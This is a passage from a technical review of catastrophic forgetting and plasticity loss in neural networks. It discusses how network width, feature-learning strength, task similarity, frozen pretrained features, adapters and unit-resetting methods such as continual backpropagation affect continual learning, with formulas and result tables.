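They conclude that forgetting changes much less beyond about 2,048 units. On clothing, though, it hardly changed at any width. On digits, it fell by 6.5 points over the six doublings up to 2,048 units and by another 4.5 points over the next five. The gain per doubling therefore dropped only from about 1.1 points to 0.9, and it disappeared only in the last doubling. The gain per added unit shrank far more, since the first 2,016 extra units removed 6.5 points of forgetting and the next 63,488 removed 4.5. Even the widest network, when trained on the rotations in sequence, scored more than 26 points below the 96.2% it reached on digits when trained on all of them at once.

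On photographs of house numbers, extra width made little difference to forgetting in networks with one hidden layer and increased it in networks with two or three. Making WideResNets 20 times wider lowered forgetting from 43.8 to 40.1 points on house numbers and from 45.6 to 40.9 on traffic signs, although forgetting rose and fell at the widths in between.

Taheri and colleagues saw gains shrink in the same way on three artificial tasks. Going from 100 to 1,000 hidden units helped, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 made almost no visible difference. Their theory of gradient descent gives a reason. Besides limiting how much an old task's training loss can rise, they limit the average gap between its test loss and its training loss after the network has learned later tasks. Up to a constant, this gap is at most

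$$\frac{\eta T}{n}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\eta T\,(K-k+1)}{\sqrt m}\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $T$ the number of steps per task, $n$ the number of examples, $m$ the number of hidden units and $k$ the old task's position among $K$ tasks. Width appears only in the exponential. If $\eta T = 100$ and $K-k+1 = 3$, the exponential is about 20 for 10,000 units, 1.35 for a million and 1.03 for 100 million. It can't fall below 1, so past a certain width only shorter training or more examples can lower the limit.

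### Wider networks and lazier networks

Graldi and colleagues explain most of these conflicts with a number, $\gamma_0$, that controls how much a network's features change during training. Leaving out constants, their network's output is the sum of the contributions of the $N$ units in its last hidden layer, divided by $\gamma_0 N$. Changing the output by 1 therefore requires each unit's contribution to change by about $\gamma_0$, whatever the width. Training is rich at $\gamma_0 = 1$ and becomes lazy as $\gamma_0$ approaches 0.

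Standard networks behave as if they divided by $\sqrt N$ instead, which is the same as setting $\gamma_0 = 1/\sqrt N$. Widening a standard network therefore also lowers $\gamma_0$, usually unintentionally. Graldi and colleagues adjusted the constants so that the two kinds of scaling agree at 64 channels and $\gamma_0 = 1$. A standard network with $N$ channels then corresponds to $\gamma_0 = \sqrt{64/N}$, which is 0.25 for 1,024 channels and 0.125 for 4,096.

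They could then separate the effect of width from the effect of laziness. They trained six-layer image networks on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes. Wider networks forgot less with standard scaling but not with $\gamma_0$ fixed at 1, where the widest networks gave almost the same results. Earlier experiments had varied width and laziness together, and most of the benefit seems to have come from laziness.

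Graldi and colleagues also calculated what happens in an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. If the network learns two tasks in turn, and $F$ is the rise in the old task's loss since training on it ended, then

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = -\sum_{i \in \text{old}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{new}} \Delta_i\, K_{ij}\, \Delta_j,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the remaining error on example $i$, and $K_{ij}$ measures how much the gradients for examples $i$ and $j$ overlap. This is the continuous version of the one-step formula for interference. In a lazy network $K_{ij}$ stays at its starting value, but in a rich one it changes during training. Solving the equations takes so much computation that they used only 30 digit images, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. Ordinary networks approached the calculated result as they got wider. With rich training the infinitely wide network still forgot,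 so no amount of extra width would have prevented it.

### The best amount of feature learning

Laziness reduces forgetting but makes each task harder to learn. Graldi and colleagues varied $\gamma_0$ to find the best compromise. At very low values, the CIFAR-10 networks forgot little but learned each task poorly. As $\gamma_0$ rose towards 0.1, they learned much better and forgetting barely increased. Above that, forgetting rose sharply while learning improved only slightly. At every width they tried, average accuracy was therefore highest at about 0.1. An engineer could find the best value with a small network and use it for a large one.

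By the conversion above, a standard network of this design would have $\gamma_0 = 0.1$ at 6,400 channels. Widening it further would make it lazier than the best compromise.

When the same networks trained on all ten classes together, both more width and more feature learning lowered the error. The best setting for ordinary training is therefore the wrong one for learning in sequence, which may be why engineers who tune a network on a fixed dataset are surprised by how much it forgets later. He, Bai and Yang (2026) reach a related conclusion from a different theory in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*. They derive a size of weight update that minimises forgetting, and their method, which adjusts the size based on gradient directions, outperformed standard training.

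The best value of $\gamma_0$ also depends on the data. In one experiment, Graldi and colleagues scrambled only part of each digit image and left the rest unchanged between tasks. The more pixels the tasks shared, the less the features changed at a given $\gamma_0$, and the closer the best value came to 1. Less similar tasks therefore need lazier training. The paper's list of contributions reverses this relationship, but its abstract and experiments agree with each other.

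Differences in laziness are also consistent with the earlier disagreements. With standard scaling, longer training changed the features more, increased forgetting and weakened the benefit of width, as Wenger and colleagues had found. Extra depth also makes standard training richer. When Graldi and colleagues used a scaling that cancels this effect, networks of different depths forgot about equally, though they describe the evidence on depth as preliminary.

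Graldi and colleagues' explanation has two weak points. First, they raised the learning rate with the square of $\gamma_0$, and they suspect that this made it too high for rich training, which could have caused part of the sharp rise in forgetting. Second, below the value of $\gamma_0$ at which forgetting rises sharply, wider networks forgot less even at the same $\gamma_0$. Above that value, width did not help, and in their smallest network it slightly increased forgetting. Something other than $\gamma_0$ must therefore link width to forgetting, and they leave open what it is.

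*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), a follow-up that varies width in deep linear networks, examines when reusing past data helps with a new task. Lazy and rich training gave different trade-offs, and extra width did not remove the difference. In lazy networks of any width, reusing old data helped only while the new task had not drifted too far from the average of the earlier ones.

### Networks that have already learned a lot

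Graldi and colleagues found one setting in which width helps even when training is rich. They divided Tiny ImageNet into five tasks. With two classes per task, width did not reduce forgetting, just as on CIFAR-10. With 40 classes per task, wider networks forgot less and were more accurate, and the best $\gamma_0$ was about 1. The features changed a lot during the first task and very little afterward, as if the first task had been pretraining. Tasks with 40 classes also contain 20 times as many images as tasks with two, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the variety or the amount of data made the difference.

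Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that larger pretrained networks forget less. They pretrained image models on about 14 million photographs in 26,000 categories, then trained them on five classes of CIFAR-10 and afterwards on the other five. A transformer with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% of its accuracy on the first five classes, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%. The largest model also learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 ten at a time, with an average accuracy loss of 1.8%.

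This result depended on pretraining. Among convolutional networks of 14 to 63 million parameters trained from random weights, larger ones did not clearly forget less. Pretrained networks begin with better features, so they might forget less because they do better on the first task. Ramasesh and colleagues tested this by stopping the pretrained networks' training on the first task when they were only as accurate as the networks trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less. Training them on the first task for ten times longer than necessary did not make them forget more.

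Pretraining didn't have to be enormous, since a model that saw only a sixteenth of the images lost about 3% on the first five classes. But CIFAR's categories resemble many of those used in pretraining, so the later tasks were not very new to the model. Ramasesh and colleagues therefore also tried house numbers and clip art, which look different from photographs of objects, and larger models did better there too. The benefit varied a lot across datasets. By their fitted curves for transformers, a model ten times larger makes about half as many errors on house numbers and about a tenth as many on flowers.

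The larger models in these experiments were often deeper as well as wider, and all of them had been trained on a lot of varied data, so width alone may not explain the result. The result also does not hold for every pretrained model. In *RL's Razor* (2025), language models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed the same trade-off between learning a new task and keeping old skills.

### Does the number of parameters predict forgetting?

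Adding parameters does not always reduce forgetting. A 28-layer WideResNet with 3.58 million parameters forgot more than a 10-layer one with 1.69 million (36.2 points against 33.8), and its average accuracy was 4.4 points lower. The larger network's extra parameters came from added depth.

Extra parameters may also do little if the network has too little data. *The Art of Not Forgetting A Local Learning Architecture for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a preliminary test that enlarged a model from 6.4 million to 29.8 million parameters. With 150,000 bytes of training data, the larger model was hardly any better. With 3.8 million bytes, its forgetting score fell from 0.148 to 0.140, about 6%. The extra data made a much bigger difference than the extra parameters.

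The clearest evidence that ordinary training wastes spare width comes from a variation by Guha and Lakshman. For each task, they trained and tested the network using only a random tenth of its hidden units. With 16,384 units, each task used about 1,640, and two tasks shared about 164 on average. On rotated digits, forgetting fell from 27.9 points to 0.2. With ordinary training, forgetting never fell below 26.6 points, even with four times as many units.

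The random choice of units did not depend on what the tasks had in common, so the improvement came only from keeping most of the weights for different tasks separate. Guha and Lakshman point out that each task can become harder to learn because it has fewer units. The user also has to specify the task at test time.

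## Does the answer depend on how new the concept is?

Guha and Lakshman's networks forgot almost nothing when each task used a random tenth of the units, whatever the tasks had in common. But whether a new concept needs a new feature does depend on what it shares with earlier tasks. The toy network with a leg unit and a horn unit can learn to score cows without new units, because the two it has already distinguish cows from dogs. Both units output zero for a parrot and for a snake, so the network must give the two animals the same score whatever its output weights are. To learn that only the parrot is a pet, it needs a new feature, either from an added unit or from retraining an old one.

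### How similar are two tasks?

People judge similarity by meaning, so a cat seems closer to a horse than to a truck. Forgetting depends on how similar the inputs are in the network's own features, which can be a different matter. Ramasesh and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, treat the network after its first task as a fixed list of features $g_1, \dots, g_p$ and let only the output weights change. The overlap between two inputs is then $\Theta(x,x') = \sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')$, and one step of size $\eta$ on the new data changes the output for an old input $x$ by

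$$\Delta f(x) = -\eta \sum_{x' \in \text{new}} \Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}.$$

A dog (1, 0) and a goat (1, 1) have an overlap of 1, while a dog and a parrot (0, 0) have none. If old and new inputs never overlap, training on the new ones can't change the old outputs. If the second task is a copy of the first, the overlap is large, but training only continues in the same direction, so overlap alone doesn't cause forgetting. Forgetting should therefore be greatest between these extremes, where the tasks overlap enough to interfere and differ enough for the interference to do harm.

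This resolved an apparent contradiction in their CIFAR-10 experiments. A network trained to distinguish two kinds of object, such as ships and trucks, forgot less when it next learned two more objects than when it learned two animals. But when the first task included two animal classes and two object classes, learning two new objects hurt the old objects more than the old animals. Their explanation is that a network trained only on objects has no reason to represent animals differently, so even animals overlap with what it has learned, while a network trained on both has already separated them.

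To test this, they added an "other" category of varied images to the first task, which encourages the network to represent unfamiliar images differently and could reduce forgetting. They also varied the similarity gradually by blending the images and labels of a new task with those of the old one, and forgetting was worst at intermediate blends. *Make Domain Shift a Catastrophic Forgetting Alleviator in Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) also presents dissimilarity as protecting against forgetting. It used style transfer to make later CIFAR-100 tasks look different from earlier ones, but average accuracy was generally lower, partly because the restyled images were harder to classify.

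Ramasesh and colleagues also measured which layers a new task changes, using centred kernel alignment. For features $X$ and $Y$ of the same images, with the mean of each feature subtracted, it is

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The value is 1 if the two sets of features differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if they are unrelated. The early layers hardly changed during the second task, while the later ones changed a lot. Freezing the earliest layers barely affected accuracy on the new task, so for another set of everyday photographs the early features were already good enough.

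### Similarity and spare parameters together

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) calculates how similarity and network size interact in a model simple enough to solve. A linear model with $p$ weights learns two tasks in turn and fits each one exactly. The inputs of the first task span $d$ dimensions. The second task has the same answers, but a random rotation mixes up $m$ of the $p$ input dimensions, much as scrambling part of an image would. The fraction $\alpha = m/p$ measures how different the tasks are, and $\beta = 1 - d/p$ measures how over-parameterised the model is.

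Forgetting is the rise in the old task's loss, averaged over rotations and scaled to remove the effect of the size of the inputs and answers. For the worst possible first dataset, it approaches $\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2$ when the model has far more weights than the data has dimensions. This is largest at $\alpha = 0.5$ and zero at both ends. With no spare weights, it is $2\alpha$, so the least similar tasks do the most harm. Their general formula gives these values for large $p$:

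| Weights per data dimension | 25% of dimensions rotated | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |

Moderately similar tasks become the hardest case only once the model has about 20 times as many weights as the data has dimensions. Going from 10 to 100 weights per dimension cuts forgetting by more than 90% for unrelated tasks, but makes no visible difference when half the dimensions are rotated.

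The reason is easiest to see if each task consists of one example. Suppose the two inputs have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$. After the first task, the model's remaining error, of size $e$, is at right angles to the old input. If it lies in the plane of the two inputs, training on the new one makes a correction of size $e\sin\theta$, which changes the old prediction by $e\sin\theta\cos\theta$. This change is $0.17e$ at 10°, $0.5e$ at 45° and zero at 90°. In many dimensions, two random inputs are nearly at right angles, so unrelated tasks hardly interfere. In two dimensions, the angle between them is typically about 45°.

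Goldfarb and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks that learned handwritten digits and letters, where each task scrambled a central square of the images differently. With layers 400 units wide, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels across in a 28-pixel image (a third to three quarters of the area). With layers of 20 units for digits and 40 for letters, intermediate and complete scrambling were about equally bad. Graldi and colleagues used the same kind of partial scrambling to show that less similar tasks need lazier training.

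The theory covers two tasks and a linear model with fixed features. It also measures spare capacity by how little of the input space the data fills, which is not the same as a network's width. Still, it gives a reason to expect that spare parameters protect old knowledge best when the new concept has little to do with it, and much less when the new concept is half familiar.

### Frozen features and a simple classifier

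A new concept may be hard to learn even if learning it causes no forgetting. An engineer can test directly whether a large pretrained model's old features are enough for the new concept by freezing all the weights and adding only a classifier.

*Revisiting Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2023) did this with a method called SimpleCIL. For each new class, SimpleCIL averages the frozen model's features over the training images. It then assigns a test image to the class whose average is closest in direction to the image's features. The method uses no gradient descent, so learning new classes doesn't overwrite what the model already knows. With a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a much larger version of ImageNet, SimpleCIL reached 86.73% accuracy on 200 bird species that arrived ten at a time. DualPrompt, which trains small additional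 inputs for the transformer as tasks arrive, reached 66.54%.

Zhou and colleagues warned that ordinary benchmarks overlap with the pretraining data and proposed four harder ones. SimpleCIL reached 84.38% on VTAB, a mixture of five image collections, and 73.15% on OmniBenchmark, which covers many subjects. It reached only 53.59% on ObjectNet and 49.44% on ImageNet-A, which contain photographs that ImageNet-trained models often misclassify.

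Their other method, APER, trains a copy of the model on the first task only, often through small added modules such as adapters. It then joins the copy's features to the original ones and freezes both. With adapters, APER raised accuracy from 54.55% to 64.33% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. It made no difference on birds and added only 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. Scaling and shifting the features instead of using adapters gave 51.48% on ImageNet-A, still far below the results on birds.

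Part of this weakness came from the classifier. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *RanPAC*, noticed that the average features of different classes are often strongly correlated, which makes it hard to tell them apart by direction. They first pass the 768 features through a fixed layer of 10,000 random units that sets negative sums to zero, which creates combinations of the original features. If $h$ is the resulting vector for an image, they compute the score of class $y$ as

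$$s_y = h^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1} c_y, \qquad G = \sum_i h_i h_i^\top,$$

where $c_y$ is the sum of $h$ over the training images of class $y$, $G$ covers all the training images, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. Both $G$ and $c_y$ are sums, so they come out the same whatever order the classes arrive in. The random layer is itself spare capacity installed before the first task, and it never trains.

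| Benchmark | Averages only | Correlations corrected | Random layer added | Adapted on first task too | Whole network trained on all data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.7% | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| VTAB | 88.4% | 91.9% | 92.2% | 92.2% | 92.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.2% | 67.6% | 71.8% | 77.9% | 86.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 49.3% | 54.4% | 58.2% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Car models | 37.7% | 62.2% | 66.0% | 77.5% | 86.9% |

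The last column shows what the same pretrained network could achieve if its features were trained on all the data at once. Frozen features with the random layer came within 2 points of that result on birds and matched it on VTAB, but fell 13 points short on ImageNet-A and 21 points short on cars. Since the network is the same size in both cases, these gaps come from missing features rather than a lack of capacity.

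Distance from the pretraining data doesn't explain the pattern well. How finely the network must distinguish between classes seems to matter at least as much as how unfamiliar the images look. VTAB includes satellite images and textures, which look less like ordinary photographs than cars do. But each of its collections has only ten classes, whereas the car benchmark requires the network to distinguish similar car models. ImageNet-A adds only difficult pictures of old classes.

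The pretrained model's features can still be improved. *Adapt before Continual Learning* (2025) adapts the pretrained model before applying an existing method. With a model pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, this raised the accuracy of McDonnell and colleagues' method on ImageNet-A from 54.59% to 58.97%.

### A new bird and a new kind of camera

How new a concept is depends on the network as well as the concept. *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) trained a small image network from scratch on 60 classes of everyday images, then gave it bird species with five pictures of each. Methods that froze the network after the first 60 classes got much worse, and the best method, which did not freeze it, ended at 38.57% accuracy. This accuracy is not comparable with that of Zhou and colleagues, because five pictures per species is a harder test than theirs.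 But the small network clearly needed new features for the birds, while the large one needed hardly any.

Suppose a frozen model has one feature for feathers and one for a red breast. A bird species it already classifies gives (10, 0), and a new species gives (10, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.995, so comparing an image with each species' average barely separates them. McDonnell and colleagues' formula, without the random layer or $\lambda$ and with one image of each species, gives the old species the weights (0.1, −1) and the new one (0, 1). Each bird then scores 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, so the model has learned the new species without any change to its features.

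Next, the same model receives pictures of both birds from an infrared camera, which does not record colour. If both now give (3, 0), every classifier that uses these features must give both birds the same scores. Neither the random layer nor any number of new units after these features can help, because they produce the same output for the same input. An earlier layer might still carry a difference, such as a warm patch on the breast, and then an adapter at that layer or some retraining could recover it. Otherwise, new units would have to take the image itself as input.

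Frozen features can sometimes still separate species in a new modality. If the infrared birds gave (3, 0) and (3, 0.3), those features would be enough, and the classifier would need only to learn the infrared version of each species. The unfamiliarity of an input is therefore a poor guide to whether the network needs new features. In *OpenEarthSensing*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected images of 189 categories of scene and object from satellites, drones and infrared sensors. When they plotted the features from an encoder designed for satellite and aerial images, they found considerable differences between the kinds of image, but the plot doesn't show whether a harbour and an airport remain distinguishable in infrared.

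Frozen pretrained networks work well on some medical images and poorly on others. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) tested a small classifier on top of a frozen dermatology model. On three sets of skin-lesion images, it beat the reference methods meant as upper bounds. The classifier also did well on top of CLIP, a general model trained on images and text. *QINA* (2026) found that no layer of a network pretrained on natural photographs was well suited to medical images such as ultrasound scans. A frozen network pretrained on fetal ultrasound did much better on a different ultrasound task. Skin images are probably easier for a model trained on photographs because they are colour pictures.

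### Adding an adapter only when inputs look new

Wang and colleagues' detector adds an adapter to a layer only if the inputs look unfamiliar to every existing adapter. Each new task passes through the layers in order, so adding an adapter to one layer can make another unnecessary in a later layer. A layer can gain at most one adapter per task, and by default only the last three layers can grow.

In the five-task test where the method added only three adapters, the land-cover images of the fourth task mostly used the adapter from an earlier remote-sensing task, and the flower images of the fifth mostly used the one trained on pets. These matches are sensible, and the method made them without any information about which tasks were alike.

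| Benchmark | Adapters from first task only | New adapters for every task | New adapters on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTAB | 83.66% | 89.09% (0.65 million added parameters) | 89.64% (0.55 million) |
| ImageNet-A | 49.90% | 52.80% (1.90 million) | 53.32% (0.56 million) |

Growing on demand was slightly more accurate than growing for every task and, on ImageNet-A, added less than a third as many parameters. Wang and colleagues also found that accuracy changed little over a wide range of detector thresholds, although too high a threshold could prevent necessary growth.

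But the 6-point gain on VTAB doesn't prove that growth was necessary. McDonnell and colleagues reached 91.9% on the same benchmark with frozen features and a corrected classifier. Their pretrained model may have been better suited to it, since classifying by plain class averages gave them 88.4%, compared with 83.61% in Wang and colleagues' tests. On ImageNet-A in ten tasks, growth on demand reached 58.46%, while frozen features with the random layer reached 58.2%. The old features therefore probably already contained some of what the new adapters provided.

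The detector also responds to unfamiliar inputs, so pictures of cars may look familiar enough to prevent growth even if the features can't separate one car model from another. A trigger based on the loss, such as the one in *LACE*, would react to the resulting errors.

More recent work suggests that several adapters may be unnecessary. In *One Adapter, One Pass*, Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero and colleagues (2026) trained a single adapter on every task in turn. When the adapter changes, the features of old classes shift, but the classifier still uses statistics from before the change. Much of the apparent forgetting came from these outdated statistics, not from worse features. After they corrected the statistics and discouraged large changes in the features, the single adapter beat multi-adapter methods on all three benchmarks. In a controlled study, separate adapters helped only when the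 tasks were clearly distinct.

*Dynamical Adapter Fusion* (2026) uses a limited form of growth. It trains a new adapter for each task, then merges it into a single global adapter, so adapter memory stays constant as the number of tasks increases.

### What would make expansion necessary?

A pretrained network needs new parts for a concept only if two conditions hold. First, the network's existing features cannot separate the new classes, even with the best possible classifier. Second, there is no practical way to retrain its existing weights to handle both old and new data. Training a network of the same size on all the data together would show whether suitable weights exist, though not how to reach them when the data arrives in sequence.

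*Are Current Continual Learning Methods Truly Agnostic?* (2025) cleanly tests the first condition using images of random pixels, each labelled 0 or 1 according to which side of an arbitrary dividing plane it fell on. A linear classifier could learn the rule from the raw pixels, but one- and two-layer classifiers could not learn it from the features of a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet. The images were certainly new, but the test did not include retraining the network, so the result doesn't show that expansion was required. The result also suggests that where added parameters connect may matter more than how many there are, since a tiny classifier succeeded once it had access to the pixels.

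*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) tested Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, two large models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on sequences of manipulation tasks. Each model was retrained on one task at a time while replaying 1,000 stored samples from each earlier task, about 20% of that task's data. After later training, success rates on old tasks rose on average by 1.6 points for Pi0 and fell by 2.7 points for GR00T. For three small models trained from scratch, they fell by 13 to 25 points.

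A version of Pi0 pretrained on images and text, but not on robot data, reached an average success rate of 89.9%, compared with 65.5% for the same architecture trained from random weights. Controlling a robot was new to this version, but it learned to do so without growing. However, the part that produces movements was untrained at first, so the model started with some spare capacity. Replay was also essential, because without it success on old tasks in one group fell by 70 points for Pi0 and 75 for GR00T.

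None of these experiments retrained a whole network on inputs unlike its pretraining data. McDonnell and colleagues trained the whole network on all the data together, but the photographs and renditions they used resembled its pretraining data in many ways. The random-pixel test used inputs unlike anything in the pretraining data, but did not retrain the network. A clean test would give one pretrained model a kind of image it had certainly never received, such as scans from a new sensor. It would compare the best classifier on frozen features, retraining with replay, and an expanded network, and check whether each still performed well on the old data.

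## Can a large fixed network keep learning indefinitely?

Most of the streams in the experiments so far ended after five to fifty tasks. A learner that runs for years must still be able to learn its thousandth concept, and a network can fail to learn new concepts even if it forgets nothing.

Dohare and colleagues tested whether a fixed network can keep learning by training it on a long sequence of equally difficult tasks, called Continual ImageNet. Each task is to distinguish two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, after training on 1,200 small images. The 1,000 classes give about half a million pairs. They tested the network only on the current pair, so forgetting did not affect the score. A convolutional network trained by ordinary gradient descent classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in the early tasks. By the 2,000th task it was only slightly better than a linear model,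 and with some step sizes it was worse.

In another test, Dohare and colleagues added the classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and trained an 18-layer network on all the classes so far, which removed the usual cause of forgetting. They compared it with an identical network retrained from random weights at every stage. The continually trained network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and ended 5% less accurate. The two networks had the same size and data, so the difference came from their training history.

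A network can get worse at a task even when its environment stays the same. On a floor with constant friction, a simulated ant-like robot learned to walk over about 3 million steps, then got much worse. After 20 million steps it failed in every episode. Its training data was never completely constant, however, because the robot's behaviour changes the data it receives.

Extra width slowed the decline but did not stop it. Dohare and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units each on a stream of scrambled-digit tasks, presenting each of the 60,000 images in a task once. The largest network had about 208 million weights, or roughly 3,500 for every image in a task, so a shortage of capacity is an unlikely cause of its decline. The comparison covered only 150 tasks because that network was slow to train, so it doesn't show how far the network would eventually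 have declined.

### What changes inside the network

Dohare and colleagues found three signs that accompany the decline: inactive units, growing weights, and representations that use fewer directions.

A unit is inactive, or dead, if it outputs zero for every input. On the scrambled digits, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks. They receive no gradient, like the dead horn unit in the toy network. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) extends this argument to exact copies of a unit, which gradient descent never separates, whatever the loss. A large network may therefore have many spare units that gradient descent can't use when the task changes.

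A unit that is always on is also a problem, as Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) explain in *Load Balancing Neurons*. It only passes on a weighted sum of its inputs, so it adds nothing that a linear model lacks. They measure each unit's firing rate (the share of inputs for which it is active) and the information in its on-off state. That state carries 1 bit if the unit fires half the time, but only 0.08 bits if it fires 1% or 99% of the time. A hundred units can distinguish up to $2^{100}$ patterns if each fires half the time, but the effective number is at most $2^{8.1}$, or about 270, if each fires 1% of the time.

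Learning can slow as weights get larger, especially in a network that normalises its signals. In such a network, multiplying a layer's weights by $c$ leaves the output unchanged but divides the gradient by $c$. The step is $c$ times smaller and the weights are $c$ times larger, so the relative change shrinks by a factor of $c^2$. If the weights triple, the same learning rate has one ninth of its former effect. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) links loss of plasticity to this shrinking effective step size.

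The last sign is a fall in the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which a layer's outputs vary. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the matrix of outputs, then

$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of them instead makes up 97% of their sum and the other three make up 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18, so the four units do little more than one unit could.

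None of these signs reliably predicts whether a network can learn. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made the decline on scrambled digits worse without making any of the signs worse. Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights slightly and adds random noise, almost eliminated the decline, although it gave a lower effective rank than ordinary training.

Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, prove that a network can have a high rank and still be unable to learn a task. In their example, the correct answer is 0 for all but two of the inputs, and 1 and −1 for those two. The hidden layer gives each input with the answer 0 a different representation, so with 100 inputs its effective rank is 98. But no hidden unit responds to the other two inputs, and every gradient is zero. The toy network had the same defect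 when it was shown a parrot and a snake. A sufficiently wide network with random weights would remove almost all the error in one step. Because a high rank does not show whether the representation suits the new labels, Wang and colleagues propose measuring the strength and reliability of the gradients on the new task itself.

### Resetting little-used units

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, keeps a network the same size but regularly replaces a few of its least useful units. It tracks a running estimate of each unit's usefulness,

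$$u_i \leftarrow \beta\, u_i + (1-\beta)\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights, and $\beta = 0.99$. A unit that outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.5 contributes 2 to the estimate, while one that outputs 0.1 with the same weights contributes 0.1. After each ordinary gradient step, the method does the following in every layer:

1. It updates the usefulness and age of each unit.
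2. It counts the units that are older than a set age, multiplies the count by a small replacement rate, and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it resets the least useful of these older units. The unit gets new random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero.
4. It sets the unit's age and usefulness to zero and subtracts 1 from the total.

The age limit is necessary because a new unit has no outgoing weights and would otherwise look useless immediately. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 1,000 updates and the replacement rate was 0.00001, so a layer of 512 units replaced about one unit every 200 steps.

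Raghunathan and colleagues initialize the units they add to a growing network in the same way. In a fixed network, the method also removes an old unit each time it adds one, which changes the output only slightly if that unit contributed little.

Continual backpropagation outperformed the other methods on Continual ImageNet and closed the gap with the retrained network on CIFAR-100, reaching 76.13% accuracy on all 100 classes. With a small penalty on large weights, it also kept the robot improving for all 50 million steps on the constant-friction floor.

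But the method can delete old knowledge. After 500 updates in which a unit outputs nothing, its usefulness falls to 0.7% of its earlier value. A unit that matters only for dogs could therefore be removed while the network trains on a long run of goats. The experiments couldn't detect this, because Continual ImageNet tested the network only on the current pair of classes and the CIFAR-100 network kept training on all its old data. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Richard Sutton, one of the method's inventors, nevertheless calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method. To support that claim, an experiment would have to withhold the old data during later training and then test the network on it.

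### Larger and better-regularised networks

A fixed network can also stay plastic without resetting units. On Continual ImageNet, Robine and colleagues kept accuracy high with two standard techniques: batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signals using the current batch, and a penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-100, a penalty for moving away from the initial weights beat continual backpropagation. Their own method adjusts each unit's threshold to keep its firing rate within a target range. On both benchmarks, it matched or beat methods that reset units.

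No single combination works everywhere, though. In experiments by Dohare and colleagues, the CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity even though it used batch normalisation and a weight penalty. On scrambled digits, a version of normalisation without the penalty made the later decline worse.

Language models benefit from stronger penalties too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. They then trained the models further on tasks such as mathematical and medical reasoning. Models with more weight decay than the usual 0.1 learned these tasks better. In one case, a setting of 0.3 gave a worse model than 0.1 before the further training but a better one afterwards. Engineers who choose the setting by the model's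 loss before further training may therefore get a model that learns new tasks less well. The models went through only one round of further training, so the experiments don't show that weight decay would preserve their ability to learn over a long stream of tasks.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained eight models on longer streams. The models had from 5 million to 314 million parameters and trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion new tokens each time. The cycle was repeated up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how fast it learned, and discarded the copy. At first, training on the other languages helped the models learn Vietnamese, especially the larger ones. Eventually every model started to learn it more slowly, the smallest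 ones after the first cycle and one with 83 million parameters after the seventh.

They estimate that the decline begins after $T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \cdot P^{0.83}$ rounds of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of parameters, not counting the table that represents tokens. The unrounded exponent, 0.8269, gives these values:

| Parameters | Tokens before the decline begins | Tokens per parameter |
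|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 22 billion | 4,500 |
| 314 million | 690 billion | 2,200 |
| 1 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1,800 |
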